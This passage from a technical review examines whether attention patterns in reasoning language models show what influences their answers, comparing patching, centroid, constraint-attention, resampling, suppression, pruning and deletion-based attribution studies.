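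Zhang and colleagues infer that these heads track the reasoning. A more modest explanation is that the answer usually restates the solution in order, and a head that helps copy or rephrase a step has to attend to that step. The diagonal would then show how the model writes up its solution, which may differ from how it reached the result.

They also used a Reasoning-Focus Head to investigate an error. The 1.5B model had to simplify an expression to 6r² − 4r − 24, but it stated in its trace that "C is 0" and then left out the −24. Averaged over all heads, the attention around that statement fell mostly on nearby words. One Reasoning-Focus Head attended about five times as much as the average to an earlier remark that 0r³ is just 0 and can be ignored. The researchers conclude that the model confused the zero coefficient of r³ with the constant term. This is plausible, but the Reasoning-Focus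 Heads also attended to the correct constant, −24, so attention alone does not single out the remark as the source of the error. Deleting the remark and regenerating the next line would test the explanation.

### Patching the trace

Zhang and colleagues also ran an intervention on a simpler task. They wrote pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and the same question about a hexagon. They gave both traces the same closing phrase so that the stated answers were at the same position. Then they copied the internal vector at the stated answer from one run into the other, one layer at a time.

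They measured the effect with the logit difference $D$, the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other:

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it produced the full difference between the two runs. In the pentagon example, patching the stated answer gave values up to about 0.5. If the original differences were 4 and −4, a value of 0.5 would leave the two answers tied. The paper reports that such patches can flip the answer, but a value of 0.5 does so only if the model started closer to the other answer.

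The effect of patching the trace token faded in the middle layers, around where patching the last tokens before the answer began to have an effect. This suggests that information about the answer moved from the trace to the answer in those layers. The pattern was consistent across the final sample of 59 question pairs for the Llama model, 67 for the 7B Qwen model and 22 for the 1.5B one.

Reasoning-Focus Heads are in roughly the same layers, but the patch replaced everything at a position and did not target those heads. The experiment supports the causal claim that an answer stated in the trace influences the final answer, but it provides only indirect evidence about the heads. A direct test would be to disable them and compare the result with disabling other heads in the same layers.

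### The attention centroid and correct answers

Chen and colleagues used the attention centroid to measure how attention moves through the trace. An answer token's centroid is the attention-weighted average of the trace positions it attends to, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a token with 20% of its trace attention at position 0.1, 30% at 0.5 and 50% at 0.9 has a centroid of 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.62.

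They compare each centroid $y_i$ with the answer token's own position $x_i$, which runs from just above 0 to 1. One score is the correlation between $x$ and $y$. Another measures how close the centroids are to the diagonal, for an answer of $A$ tokens:

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{A}(y_i - x_i)^2}$$

Suppose an answer has five tokens, at positions 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, with centroids of 0.30, 0.35, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. The correlation is 0.98 and the diagonal score is 0.92. A centroid that stayed at 0.6 would still get a diagonal score of 0.72, so a moderately high score is weak evidence of movement. The correlation ignores how far the centroid moves, so it would be 1 for a centroid that rose evenly from 0.50 to 0.54.

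The models were R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and the main task was GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Averaged over 100 correct solutions per model, attention in the middle-to-late layers followed a soft diagonal. Answer tokens also attended repeatedly to passages such as the conditions of the problem, the plan and the conclusion. On MATH-500, where traces are longer, the diagonal was broader and less regular.

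To find out whether this pattern predicts correctness, three annotators judged whether solutions by the Llama model showed it. The table leaves out three solutions in the random sample that the annotators disagreed about.

| Sample | Solutions | Pattern present | Pattern absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Correct | 159 | 12 |
| Random | Incorrect | 3 | 23 |
| Balanced | Correct | 48 | 2 |
| Balanced | Incorrect | 4 | 46 |

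Predicting correctness from the pattern would be right for 94% of solutions in the balanced sample and 92% in the random sample. In the random sample, predicting that every solution is correct would be right for 87%.

This is strong predictive evidence for one model on one dataset, but other features of the trace could predict correctness too. Hard problems tend to produce long traces with many false starts, which would make both an error and an irregular attention map more likely. Comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem, with traces of similar length, would reduce this confounding. If the annotators could see which answers were correct, that could also have influenced their judgments.

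Chen and colleagues then used the attention scores to select examples for activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state to shift its behavior. They computed the vector from the difference between correct solutions with high scores and incorrect solutions with low ones. On GSM8K, the Llama model's accuracy was 85.8% without steering, 86.7% with ordinary steering and 88.1% with their version. Their version also used separate vectors for the trace and the answer, so the 1.4-point gain over ordinary steering may not all come from how they selected examples. When they steered only the answer, accuracy was 86.6%.

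These gains show that the scores are useful for choosing examples. But the vector can change much else in the model besides attention, so the gains do not establish that the forward movement of attention makes answers correct.

The two studies have two models in common and both found a diagonal, but it ends in different places. Zhang and colleagues' lines often stop at the first sign of checking, while Chen and colleagues' centroids tend to continue to the end of the trace. Averaging could explain some of the difference, because the centroid of a head that attends to both a step and a later check falls between the two. GSM8K traces are also shorter, so they may contain less checking after the first solution.

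### Attention to constraints in the prompt

Reasoning sometimes makes models worse at following instructions. Li, Yu and colleagues tested this in *When Thinking Fails* (2025), using prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. Asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reason first reduced the share of constraints it satisfied from 75.2% to 59.0%. Most of the other models they tested also got worse.

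To look for an explanation, they had GPT-4o mark the words in each prompt that state a constraint. Their measure, constraint attention, is the average attention weight on those words. If $C$ is the set of constraint tokens and $a_j^{(\ell,t)}$ is the attention to token $j$ in layer $\ell$ at generation step $t$, averaged over heads, then

$$\alpha^{(\ell,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(\ell,t)}$$

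They averaged this over the answer tokens, then subtracted the average with reasoning from the average without it. They tested two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which reasoned because they were prompted to, so it is uncertain whether the results apply to models trained to reason.

In most cases, constraint attention was lower with reasoning. Dilution alone could explain this, because attention is then spread over the reasoning text as well as the prompt.

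Constraint attention fell more, on average, when reasoning worsened the response than when it improved it. The difference was clearest in the early and middle layers. Dilution would explain this difference only if harmful reasoning were also longer, but Li, Yu and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the length of the reasoning and its effect on performance.

Answer length could still affect the result. Typical failures included exceeding word limits and adding unrequested explanations. A longer answer also dilutes attention to the prompt, so the failure itself could lower the measured attention. Comparing only the first 50 answer tokens would help distinguish low attention that leads to failure from low attention caused by a longer answer.

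The measure also leaves out the model's restatements of constraints in its reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to end a cover letter with an exact phrase and no further text. It restated this requirement in its reasoning and then followed it. If an open-weight model did the same, its answer tokens could attend to the restatement in the trace, and constraint attention would be low even though the model was using the constraint. Adding the restatements to the bin would make the measure fairer.

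The paper therefore shows at most that attention predicts failure, and its evidence is a difference between group averages. The researchers tested four remedies, including a classifier that decides when the model should reason. These improved many results without directly changing attention.

### Restated questions

Many reasoning models begin their traces by restating the question. *Echoes as Anchors* calls this an echo and estimates that it occurs in 71–86% of GSM8K traces from three open-weight models. The estimate comes from a classifier that matched the labels on 91% of test examples.

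DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered 63.8% of problems correctly in the 985 traces with an echo and 57.2% in the 334 without one. The difference is about two standard errors, and according to the paper, the problems in the two groups may differ in difficulty. The table shows the share of last-layer attention from answer tokens that goes to the beginning of the answer.

| Outcome | With echo | Without echo |
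|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.1374 | 0.1328 |
| Incorrect | 0.1046 | 0.0987 |

This attention was about 0.033 higher in correct responses than in incorrect ones, but only about 0.005 higher in traces with an echo than in traces without one. The bin also contains neither the question nor the echo, so these figures only weakly support the paper's idea that restating a question refocuses the model's attention on it.

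The paper also reports that putting an echo back into failed GSM8K traces raised accuracy by 7.9 to 10.4 points in two reasoning models, but not in a base model. This supports the claim that the echoed text can improve accuracy, but does not show how. The echo could help by moving the question closer to the answer, by changing how the model starts its solution, or in some other way.

Later text can draw on the echo instead of the original question. A study that compares attention to the prompt across traces should therefore record which traces contain an echo and put the echo in a separate bin.

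### Prompt Attention Share and runaway reasoning

Reasoning models sometimes keep rechecking a finished solution or repeat the same text until they run out of tokens. In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used attention to detect such responses while the model was still writing them. They sorted responses from five models, including QwQ-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash, into four states: direct answering, effective reflection, excessive reflection and persistent looping.

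Their first measure, Prompt Attention Share (PAS), divides the context into the prompt and the generated text, uses the current token as the query, and averages over all layers. The paper describes PAS as the prompt's share of attention, but its main formula adds up the attention on the generated text.

PAS is far more likely to measure attention to the prompt than to the generated text. In looping responses from GLM-4.7-Flash, PAS divided by its uniform share reached 44.25 after 4,000 generated tokens. A ratio this high would require a prompt of at least about 173,000 tokens if PAS measured attention to the generated text, but one of 92 tokens or fewer if it measured attention to the prompt. The paper's later intervention also treats PAS as the prompt's share. But the main discussion of the results sometimes interprets a high value as attention to the generated text, so its account of what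 happens in each state is unreliable.

The prompt bin also includes the first token. If that token alone received 65% of the attention, a 60-token prompt would have a ratio of 44 after 4,000 generated tokens, even if the rest of the prompt received none. Excluding the first token would show whether the reported rise reflects the prompt's content.

The second measure instead uses one bin for all occurrences of each token. It measures how similarly the current token divides its attention among these bins in the prompt and in the generated text. If the current token splits its prompt attention 50–50 between "12" and "apples", and its attention to the generated text 90–10, the similarity is 1 − ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.6. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the average similarity was 0.81 for direct answering and 0.71 for effective reflection, but 0.12 for excessive reflection and 0.39 for loops. In GLM-4.7-Flash,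 however, loops averaged 0.75, close to the value for normal responses.

A classifier called RADAR combines the trend in PAS, the level of this similarity and the logarithm of the number of tokens generated so far. It identified the state correctly for 89.8% of responses, averaged over the five models. It also gave early warnings for questions with a missing premise, where the combined probability of the two harmful states passed 50% after 450 tokens on average, while repetition began after 4,447.

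But each state's training examples came from a single source, so RADAR could partly be detecting the kind of prompt rather than the state. Direct answers came from GSM8K, effective reflection from a set of graduate science questions, and the harmful states from two attacks designed to make models reason excessively or loop. The results on new sources are mixed. RADAR classified all the successful missing-premise examples correctly, but only 48–68% of responses to econometrics questions.

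When the attack that targets excessive reflection failed, RADAR still classified most responses as excessive reflection. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that these responses really did over-reflect but stopped short of a loop, and they show one that kept reconsidering a settled result. RADAR would also give this classification if it were recognising the attack itself. But when looping attacks failed, it correctly classified at least 85% of responses as normal in three of four models, so it does not simply respond to any attack.

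The researchers then changed the attention weights directly. When RADAR predicted a harmful state with enough confidence, a program rescaled the weights in selected layers. It moved the prompt's share of attention towards the level in normal responses, and reduced attention to tokens that were getting more attention in the generated text than in the prompt. The loop rate fell in every model, and the average fell from 37.0% to 27.2%. The largest reduction was 16 percentage points, in both DeepSeek models, and the smallest was 2.4 points, in Qwen3.6-27B. All the reported rates are multiples of 0.8%, which would fit 125 prompts per model, and the smallest reduction would then be only three prompts.

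This is the most direct causal evidence in these studies, and it suggests that the distribution of attention helps to sustain loops. But almost any disturbance might interrupt a repeating pattern, so it does not show that the particular correction matters. Redistributing the same amount of attention at random in the same layers would be a useful control. Accuracy on ordinary questions also rose by 10.4 points in Qwen3.6-27B, much more than its loop rate fell. A correction aimed at runaway reasoning should have little effect on normal responses, so something else may have changed.

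### Tool results in search agents

A search agent alternates between reasoning, calling a search tool and reading the results, all of which stay in its context. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, found that tool results made up more than 85% of the content in long searches by Qwen models. They separated attention to these results from attention to the agent's own reasoning and compared the two across the search. Tool results received lower attention weights than reasoning, and their weights dropped sharply outside the most recent turns. Attention to the reasoning was highest near the beginning and end of the search and low in the middle.

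Whether the agent relied more on its reasoning than on tool results depends on whether one averages the attention weights per token or sums them. Suppose reasoning tokens make up 15% of the context, tool results make up the rest, and each reasoning token gets three times the attention of a tool-result token. The tool results still receive 0.85/(0.85 + 0.45), or 65%, of the total attention, so they can have a large influence overall even though each token gets little attention.

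The researchers also tested replacing all but the five most recent tool results with placeholders, while letting the agent reopen pages it had already found. On a benchmark of difficult search questions, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 62.9% to 74.6% with the best search tool. The benefit was small or absent for the strongest agents. Tongyi-DeepResearch fell from 80.7% to 79.6%, and on GAIA, another benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 72.8% to 68.0%. The GAIA percentages fit a test of 103 questions, so GPT-OSS-120B's drop would be five questions.

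Zhang, Xu and colleagues use the attention results to argue that masking helps because it removes text the agent was mostly ignoring. But masking also led agents to search more. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made 53.5 more tool calls per question with masking, and these extra calls could account for much of the improvement. Giving the unmasked agent the same number of calls would help separate the two effects.

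The losses from removing old results suggest that a result can be useful even when it usually receives little attention. It could be important during one decision and receive almost no attention otherwise, and an average over many turns would hide this.

### Comparing the studies

The table lists the strongest claim that each study's attention data support, together with what the researchers changed in their experiments.

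| Study | Main bins | Claim about attention | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Six segments of the context | Descriptive | Internal vectors at a stated answer |
| Chen and colleagues | Positions in the trace | Predictive | Internal vectors during generation |
| Li, Yu and colleagues | Constraint words | Predictive, from group averages | Whether and how the model reasons |
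| *Echoes as Anchors* | Beginning of the answer | Predictive, from group averages | Text of the trace |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Prompt, generated text and repeated tokens | Predictive, partly causal | Attention weights |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Reasoning and tool results | Descriptive | Text of the context |

Several of these studies report attention to the prompt, but their figures are not comparable. Suppose a 100-token prompt contains 20 constraint tokens, and a query puts 50% of its attention on the first token and 0.1% on each of the other 99. PAS would be about 60%. The six-segment analysis puts the first token in its own bin, so the rest of the prompt would have about 10%. Constraint attention is a per-token average, so it would be 0.1%. PAS is also calculated for each response token in turn, while the other two measures average over the answer.

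The studies also differ on what low attention to the prompt means. In the distilled R1 models, answer tokens attended little to the question, yet the models answered most of the problems correctly. In the instruction-following study, larger drops in attention to the constraints were associated with worse answers. Both findings can be true because, by the end of a mathematics trace, the model has usually turned the question into intermediate results, which the answer can draw on. But a constraint such as a ban on commas applies to every sentence of the answer, and a trace that plans only the content may never mention it.

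## Tests of attention against the effect of changing the text

To find out whether attention tracks influence, researchers have to measure both in the same model. Xue and colleagues did this with a letter-counting task. Every letter should influence the answer equally, so the correct pattern of influence is clear in advance, which is rarely true of a mathematics problem.

### The letter-counting task

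The model sees one letter per turn of a conversation and has to decide which of two target letters appeared more often. The main condition has 40 letters in random order, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. A program fills in "WAIT" as the model's reply to each of the first 39 letters. After the last letter, the model answers the same conversation in two ways, once directly and once after writing a reasoning trace of up to 4,096 tokens. The researchers tested seven models with 200 letter sequences per condition, and recorded attention in four of them (two Qwen3.5 and two Gemma 4 models).

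They estimated the influence of each position with a regression:

$$y_t = b + \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i x_{ti} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the model's score for the first target minus its score for the second in trial $t$, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error. The variable $x_{ti}$ is 1 if the letter at position $i$ is the first target, −1 if it is the second, and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ measures how far a target letter at position $i$ moves the answer towards that letter. The researchers used ridge regression, which penalises large weights to make the estimates less noisy.

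A model that counts the letters properly gives every position equal weight. Another model might, for example, give four positions weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. For the sequence A, A, A, B, the first three letters add 0.3 in favour of A and the last subtracts 0.9, so this model answers B even though the sequence has three As and one B.

Because the letters are in random order, the weights estimate how much each position affects the answer. When the model reasons, it writes a new trace for every sequence, so the weights measure total effects. The weights are also closely tied to accuracy. In the main condition the two counts always differ by four, and a model that was always right and equally confident would have almost perfectly even weights whatever method it used, so even weights provide little information about that method.

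For attention, the query is the position that produces the answer, and each original letter is a bin. The researchers averaged the attention over a small set of heads, which they had selected because those heads attended to the letters in other conversations. They then rescaled the attention to add up to one over the letters, so an even spread over 40 letters would give each letter 2.5%.

### Even influence and uneven attention

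Without reasoning, the models gave the correct answer about the same average log-probability as an uninformed guess would. Their influence weights had a small peak at the first letters, stayed low through most of the sequence, and rose steeply at the end. Attention had a similar shape, with a weak peak at the first letter and a strong one at the last. The attention profile was therefore a reasonable guide to which letters influenced direct answers, although its peak at the first letter may partly reflect that models generally attend to early tokens.

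With reasoning, the models did better at every length and difficulty, and the influence weights became nearly even, so letters in the middle affected the answer about as much as any others. The attention profile hardly changed, and at 20, 40 and 60 letters the answer still attended mostly to the first and last letters and very little to the middle. Anyone who relied on this profile would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored most of the sequence.

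The model probably based its answer on counts it had written in its trace. In one trial with Gemma-4-E2B-it, attention from the trace moved through the letters in order while the model counted, then again while it checked the result. Part of the attention from the answer position went to the written counts and conclusions. A Qwen3.5-4B trial was similar but had no second pass. A letter in the middle could therefore influence the answer through the count without receiving any attention from the answer position, as in the relay case. In every model, traces also got markedly longer as the number of letters increased, which fits going through the letters one at a time.

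This explanation is based on trials that Xue and colleagues chose as illustrations, although they report that most of the others they inspected looked similar. A direct test would be to swap the two counts in a finished trace and see whether the answer changes. The researchers propose changing the counts or disrupting attention to them, but ran neither experiment.

The results refute the idea that reasoning helps by letting the answer attend more evenly to the original letters. They are also a counterexample to the wider assumption that an answer's attention to the prompt shows how much each part of the prompt mattered overall.

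Xue and colleagues do not rule out that the model already had a count before it started reasoning. By the last turn, the internal vector at the last letter could contain a running total of the earlier letters. Attention to that letter would then give the answer information about the whole sequence, and reasoning might help only by making the total easier to use. They think it more likely that reasoning creates the count, but acknowledge that they did not look for a running total in the model's internal vectors.

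The results also do not show that attention fails to track direct effects. To measure those effects, the researchers would have to change a letter, keep the old trace and see how the answer's probability changes. If the last letter had the largest direct effect, the attention profile would be accurate for direct effects. The rescaling hides how much attention the letters received in total. If reasoning reduced their share from 30% to 3% and left the proportions between them unchanged, the two profiles would be identical.

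A second experiment provides some evidence that attention and influence can change together when there is no trace. The models played ten 20-letter games in one conversation, always answering directly. The only feedback after each game was whether the answer was right. In the last three games, the final letter had more influence and received a larger share of the attention on the current game's letters than in the first three. But the conversation grew longer and feedback accumulated over the same games, so the experiment cannot show which caused the change.

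### Counterfactual importance

Ordinary reasoning problems have no known pattern of influence to compare with attention, so researchers have to estimate one. Bogdan and colleagues did this by resampling. For a sentence $S$ in a trace, they generated 100 rollouts (continuations through to the final answer) that keep $S$ and 100 that start just before it, in which the model writes some other sentence $T$ in its place.

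To discard replacements that mean much the same as $S$, the researchers convert both sentences into vectors with a separate language model and keep the rollout only if the cosine similarity between them is below 0.8. This was the median similarity in their data, so the filter removes about half of the replacements overall. Counterfactual importance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the remaining answers and the answers with the sentence kept:

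$$I(S) = \sum_a p(a \mid T \not\approx S)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid T \not\approx S)}{p(a \mid S)}$$

Suppose 80% of rollouts answer 19 and 20% answer 20 when the sentence is present. When a different sentence replaces it, 40% answer 19 and 60% answer 20. The original sentence's importance is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

One problem in the study is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four to get 20, which is wrong because the first digit begins with a zero in binary. In sentence 13, it proposes converting the number to decimal instead, which leads to the correct answer of 19. This sentence had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces an immediate answer, missed it because the model has only proposed the calculation at that point.

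On average, sentences that state a plan or express uncertainty had higher counterfactual importance than calculations. They also received more attention from receiver heads, which concentrate on a few earlier sentences. The two measures differed for self-checking sentences, which received a lot of attention from receiver heads but had low counterfactual importance. A model may attend strongly to its own checks even when it would give the same answer without them.

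To compare attention with influence sentence by sentence, the researchers also measured the effect of one sentence on another as the change in the probability that the later sentence, or one with nearly the same meaning, appears in the rollout. In one trace, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39.

### Attention suppression

Resampling measures total effects, so it cannot distinguish a sentence that a later step uses directly from one that only led the model towards that step. To measure direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues used attention suppression, which blocks all later attention to one sentence in every layer and head. They calculated the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the block at each later token, then averaged the logarithms of these divergences over each later sentence.

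Suppression puts the model in a state that it never encountered in training, because later sentences still refer to a result that the model can no longer attend to. The attention weights in each head must also still add up to one. If a head had 40% of its attention on the blocked sentence, every other weight increases by a factor of 1.67, and the head's output changes even if the content of the sentence was irrelevant. KL divergence includes this disruption because it measures any change in the predictions. Blocking an unimportant sentence of the same length at a similar position would give some idea of how large the disruption is.

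Taking logarithms before averaging creates another difficulty, because it favours small, widespread changes over a large change to the one token that matters. Suppose that blocking one sentence produces a divergence of 2 at one token in a later sentence, a number, and 0.001 at the other 19 tokens. Blocking a different sentence produces a divergence of 0.01 at all 20. The plain average is ten times higher for the first sentence, but the average logarithm is higher for the second (−4.6 compared with −6.5). According to Wei and colleagues, the *Thought Anchors* paper specifies the logarithm, but the published code leaves it out.

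### What the correlations support

Bogdan and colleagues compared the three methods on the same 20 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They calculated rank correlations within each trace and then averaged them.

| Comparison | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head score and effect on later sentences, by resampling | .22 | .17 to .30 |
| Receiver-head score and effect on later sentences, by suppression | .19 | .10 to .28 |
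| Suppression and resampling, all pairs of sentences | .20 | .12 to .27 |
| Suppression and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | .34 | .27 to .40 |

The agreement is consistent but weak. The first correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces and the third in 19. If the scores are roughly normal, a correlation of .22 means that, of two sentences chosen at random, the one with the higher receiver-head score has the larger effect about 57% of the time. For a correlation of .34, the figure is about 62%. Receiver-head scores are therefore much too unreliable to show that a particular sentence shaped the answer.

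Noise in the resampling scores partly explains the weak correlation. If a later sentence appears in half of the rollouts, and 50 replacements remain after the filter, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Many of the effects the paper discusses are between 6 and 25 points. If half of the variation in the resampling scores and a fifth of the variation in the attention scores were noise, a true correlation of .35 would appear as .22. Splitting the rollouts in half and correlating the results from each half would show how reliable the resampling scores are.

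Some of the noise may also be systematic. When the researchers calculate a sentence's overall effect on later sentences, they take absolute values, so random errors add up instead of cancelling out. A sentence with no effect would appear to change the probability of a later sentence by about 7 percentage points on average with 50 replacements, and by about 13 with ten. A sentence that the model nearly always writes at a given place has few different replacements, so it could look more influential than it is.

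The agreement may also be weak because attention relates more closely to direct effects, while resampling measures total effects. The higher correlation between suppression and resampling for nearby sentences is consistent with this, because nearby sentences have less text between them for indirect effects to pass through. But if this were the main reason, receiver-head scores should agree better with suppression than with resampling, and they agreed about equally well with both (.19 and .22). Either receiver-head scores are a poor measure of direct effects too, or the disruption from suppression makes the comparison unreliable.

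Position alone could produce some of the agreement. Sentences tend to affect their neighbours more than distant text, whether the effect is measured by suppression or resampling, so the two measures would correlate across all pairs even if they agreed on nothing except distance. Restricting the comparison to nearby pairs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the next sentence is still closer than the fourth. Receiver-head scores also depend on position. A better test would correlate the scores only among sentences at similar positions and among pairs the same distance apart. Repeating the comparison with randomly chosen heads would also help, since they might predict the effects nearly as well.

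Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations between suppression and resampling substantial, given the noise and the difference between the two kinds of effect. They use these correlations to justify a detailed map of the base-16 problem. In the map, the early doubt about the 20-bit answer influences the later discovery of a discrepancy, which leads the model to explain it. The map is plausible, and many of its sentences also receive high attention from receiver heads. However, an average correlation of .20 is weak evidence for any single link.

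All of these figures come from one model and ten problems. Small replications, such as those on forums, would be tentative even if carefully done. The third correlation varied enough between traces that a replication with only five traces would have a confidence interval of roughly 0 to .40, which is too wide to confirm or contradict the published value.

### Removing steps that get little attention

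Pruning tests use the model's accuracy as the measure of influence. If steps with little attention don't matter, removing them should do no harm. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Think Clearly*, tested this while the model was still reasoning. Their method works as follows:

1. Every 200 tokens or so, insert a message saying that time is up and asking for a one-sentence summary, followed by the closing think tag.
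2. Measure the attention from that tag to each token of the trace.
3. Divide the trace into steps at words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", and average the attention within each step.
4. Delete the stored keys and values of a fixed number of tokens, starting with the steps that received the least attention.
5. Remove the inserted message and let the model continue.

On six benchmarks, mostly competition and school mathematics, average accuracy rose from 57.9% to 63.4% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 52.6% to 55.9% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The text the method deleted therefore seems to have been unnecessary, and perhaps harmful.

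The improvement does not show that attention identified the right text to delete, so Choi and colleagues also deleted tokens at random. They compared both approaches with H2O, an existing method that removes the tokens with the lowest accumulated attention. The table shows the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

| Tokens deleted | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
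|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7% | 23.3% |
| Random | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Lowest accumulated attention (H2O) | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| Steps with little attention from the closing tag | 46.7% | 36.7% |

Over both years, with 30 problems each, the model solved 18 without deletion, 21 with random deletion, 20 with H2O and 25 with the new method. Random deletion achieved nearly half of the improvement, and the other four problems could easily be due to chance, since the researchers used one fixed random seed.

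The length limit may also have affected the results. Responses had to end within 8,192 tokens, and without deletion the average number of stored tokens on the two AIME sets was above 7,000, so many responses probably reached the limit before finishing. Any change that made the model finish sooner could then raise accuracy, regardless of which tokens it removed.

When the researchers deleted much more of the trace, choosing tokens by attention had little advantage over choosing them by position. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 42.6% of MATH-500 problems with all its usual tokens stored. With half as many stored, it solved 40.2% using the researchers' method and 39.4% using StreamingLLM, which ignores attention and keeps only the earliest and most recent tokens. With a quarter as many, the figures were 36.0% and 35.4%, a difference of three problems out of 500.

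Pruning tests are weak evidence because reasoning traces contain redundant steps. A model may state a result, check it and then state it again, so deleting either copy does no harm, regardless of which received more attention. The method may also delete a step after the model has used it, when later text already contains what the model needs. If most steps are dispensable for these reasons, almost any rule for choosing which to delete will appear to work.

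A better test compares deleting high-attention text with deleting the same amount of low-attention text from the same traces. Nie and colleagues did this with their best Key-Focus Head, and only deleting the highest-scoring steps did much harm. That result has its own limits, but it is stronger evidence than an improvement from pruning alone.

*FROST* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also describes its method as pruning steps with low attention, but the method does not remove anything from an existing trace. It adds 1 to the softmax's denominator, which lets a head attend to almost nothing. The resulting formula is the learned-sink formula of the gpt-oss models with the sink's score fixed at zero. The researchers then fine-tune the model on mathematics problems with worked solutions, and it learns to write shorter traces.

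For Phi-4-Reasoning, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.7% to 51.7%, while the average response fell from 1,414 tokens to 450. The same fine-tuning with an ordinary softmax gave 42.3% and 1,596 tokens, so the new softmax made a difference. But the shorter responses are new text from a changed model, so they do not show that the original model could have answered as well without the steps it attended to least. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may sometimes remove important steps that receive little attention.

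The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The unmodified Phi-4-Reasoning solved only 6.7% of the AIME 2024 problems, or two out of 30. The paper lists the model's average response length as 1,017.70 tokens on both AIME 2024 and the much easier GSM8K, which suggests an error in the table. The overall accuracy gain of 26.7% in the abstract is relative, and most of it comes from Magistral-Small, whose average accuracy rose from 20.6% to 32.8%.

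### Attribution by deletion

AttriCoT, the method of Wei and colleagues, obtains attributions without using attention weights. It deletes one unit at a time, such as a sentence, and scores the effect on each later unit by how much that later unit's average log-probability per token falls. Each deletion gives scores for all later units, so the number of passes through the model grows only linearly with the number of units.

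The table compares the costs for a trace of 144 sentences.

| Method | Computation | What can change after the sentence | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binned attention | 1 pass | Nothing, because there is no edit | Where the model attends |
| Attention suppression | 144 passes | Internal vectors | Direct effects |
| AttriCoT | 144 passes, plus one for each unit of the prompt | Internal vectors | Direct effects |
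| Resampling | 14,400 generated continuations | All later text | Total effects |

Deleting a sentence also gives the model unusual text, but the result is still an ordinary sequence of tokens, and models often process text that skips a step. Suppression leaves a gap in the middle of the sequence that no ordinary text would produce. AttriCoT needs only log-probabilities, so it also works on models whose attention is inaccessible, if the provider supplies log-probabilities for the edited text.

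Wei and colleagues tested how well several methods rank earlier units by importance. They deleted the highest-ranked units, up to 20% of the total, and measured how far the log-probability of a later unit fell. The table shows the area under the resulting curve on GSM8K, where higher is better. The values are comparable only within a column. Prompting means asking a language model to rank the units. For this method, the table gives the best result of several versions.

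| Method | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | R1-distilled Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| Suppression, without logarithm | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Suppression, with logarithm | 183.3 | 169.5 | 116.1 | 98.5 |
| Prompting | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| Attention intervention in one layer | 107.1 | 111.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

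AttriCoT did best on all four models here, and on almost every combination of model and dataset in four further benchmarks. This is partly because the test resembles the method. AttriCoT ranks units by how much deleting them lowers the log-probability, and the test measures how much deleting several together lowers it. The paper appeared at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. An independent comparison with resampling on the same traces would be stronger evidence.

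The last row tests a different method from binned attention. Wei and colleagues set the attention weights on a unit to zero in a single layer and passed the result through a small network to estimate the new predictions. This takes less compute than AttriCoT but leaves out the effects in all other layers. They did not test plain attention shares or learned combinations of them, such as AT2, so it is unknown how binned attention would rank in this comparison.

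AttriCoT's results suggest a pattern to compare an attention profile with. The prompt's influence, relative to that of earlier output, was high at the start of the output, fell, then rose again between about 50% and 80% of the way through. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the question to check its answer, but have not yet confirmed this. If attention to the prompt, corrected for length and distance, followed the same curve on the same traces, that would be better evidence for binned attention than the attention profile alone.

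AttriCoT has the same difficulty with redundancy as the pruning tests, because it deletes only one copy of a repeated number at a time. A second version also deletes random pairs of units, but this improved the results only slightly. With 150 units there are 11,175 pairs, and this version tests 150 of them, so it has about a 1% chance of deleting both copies together. Even when it does, its linear formula, like AT2's, can only add separate scores.
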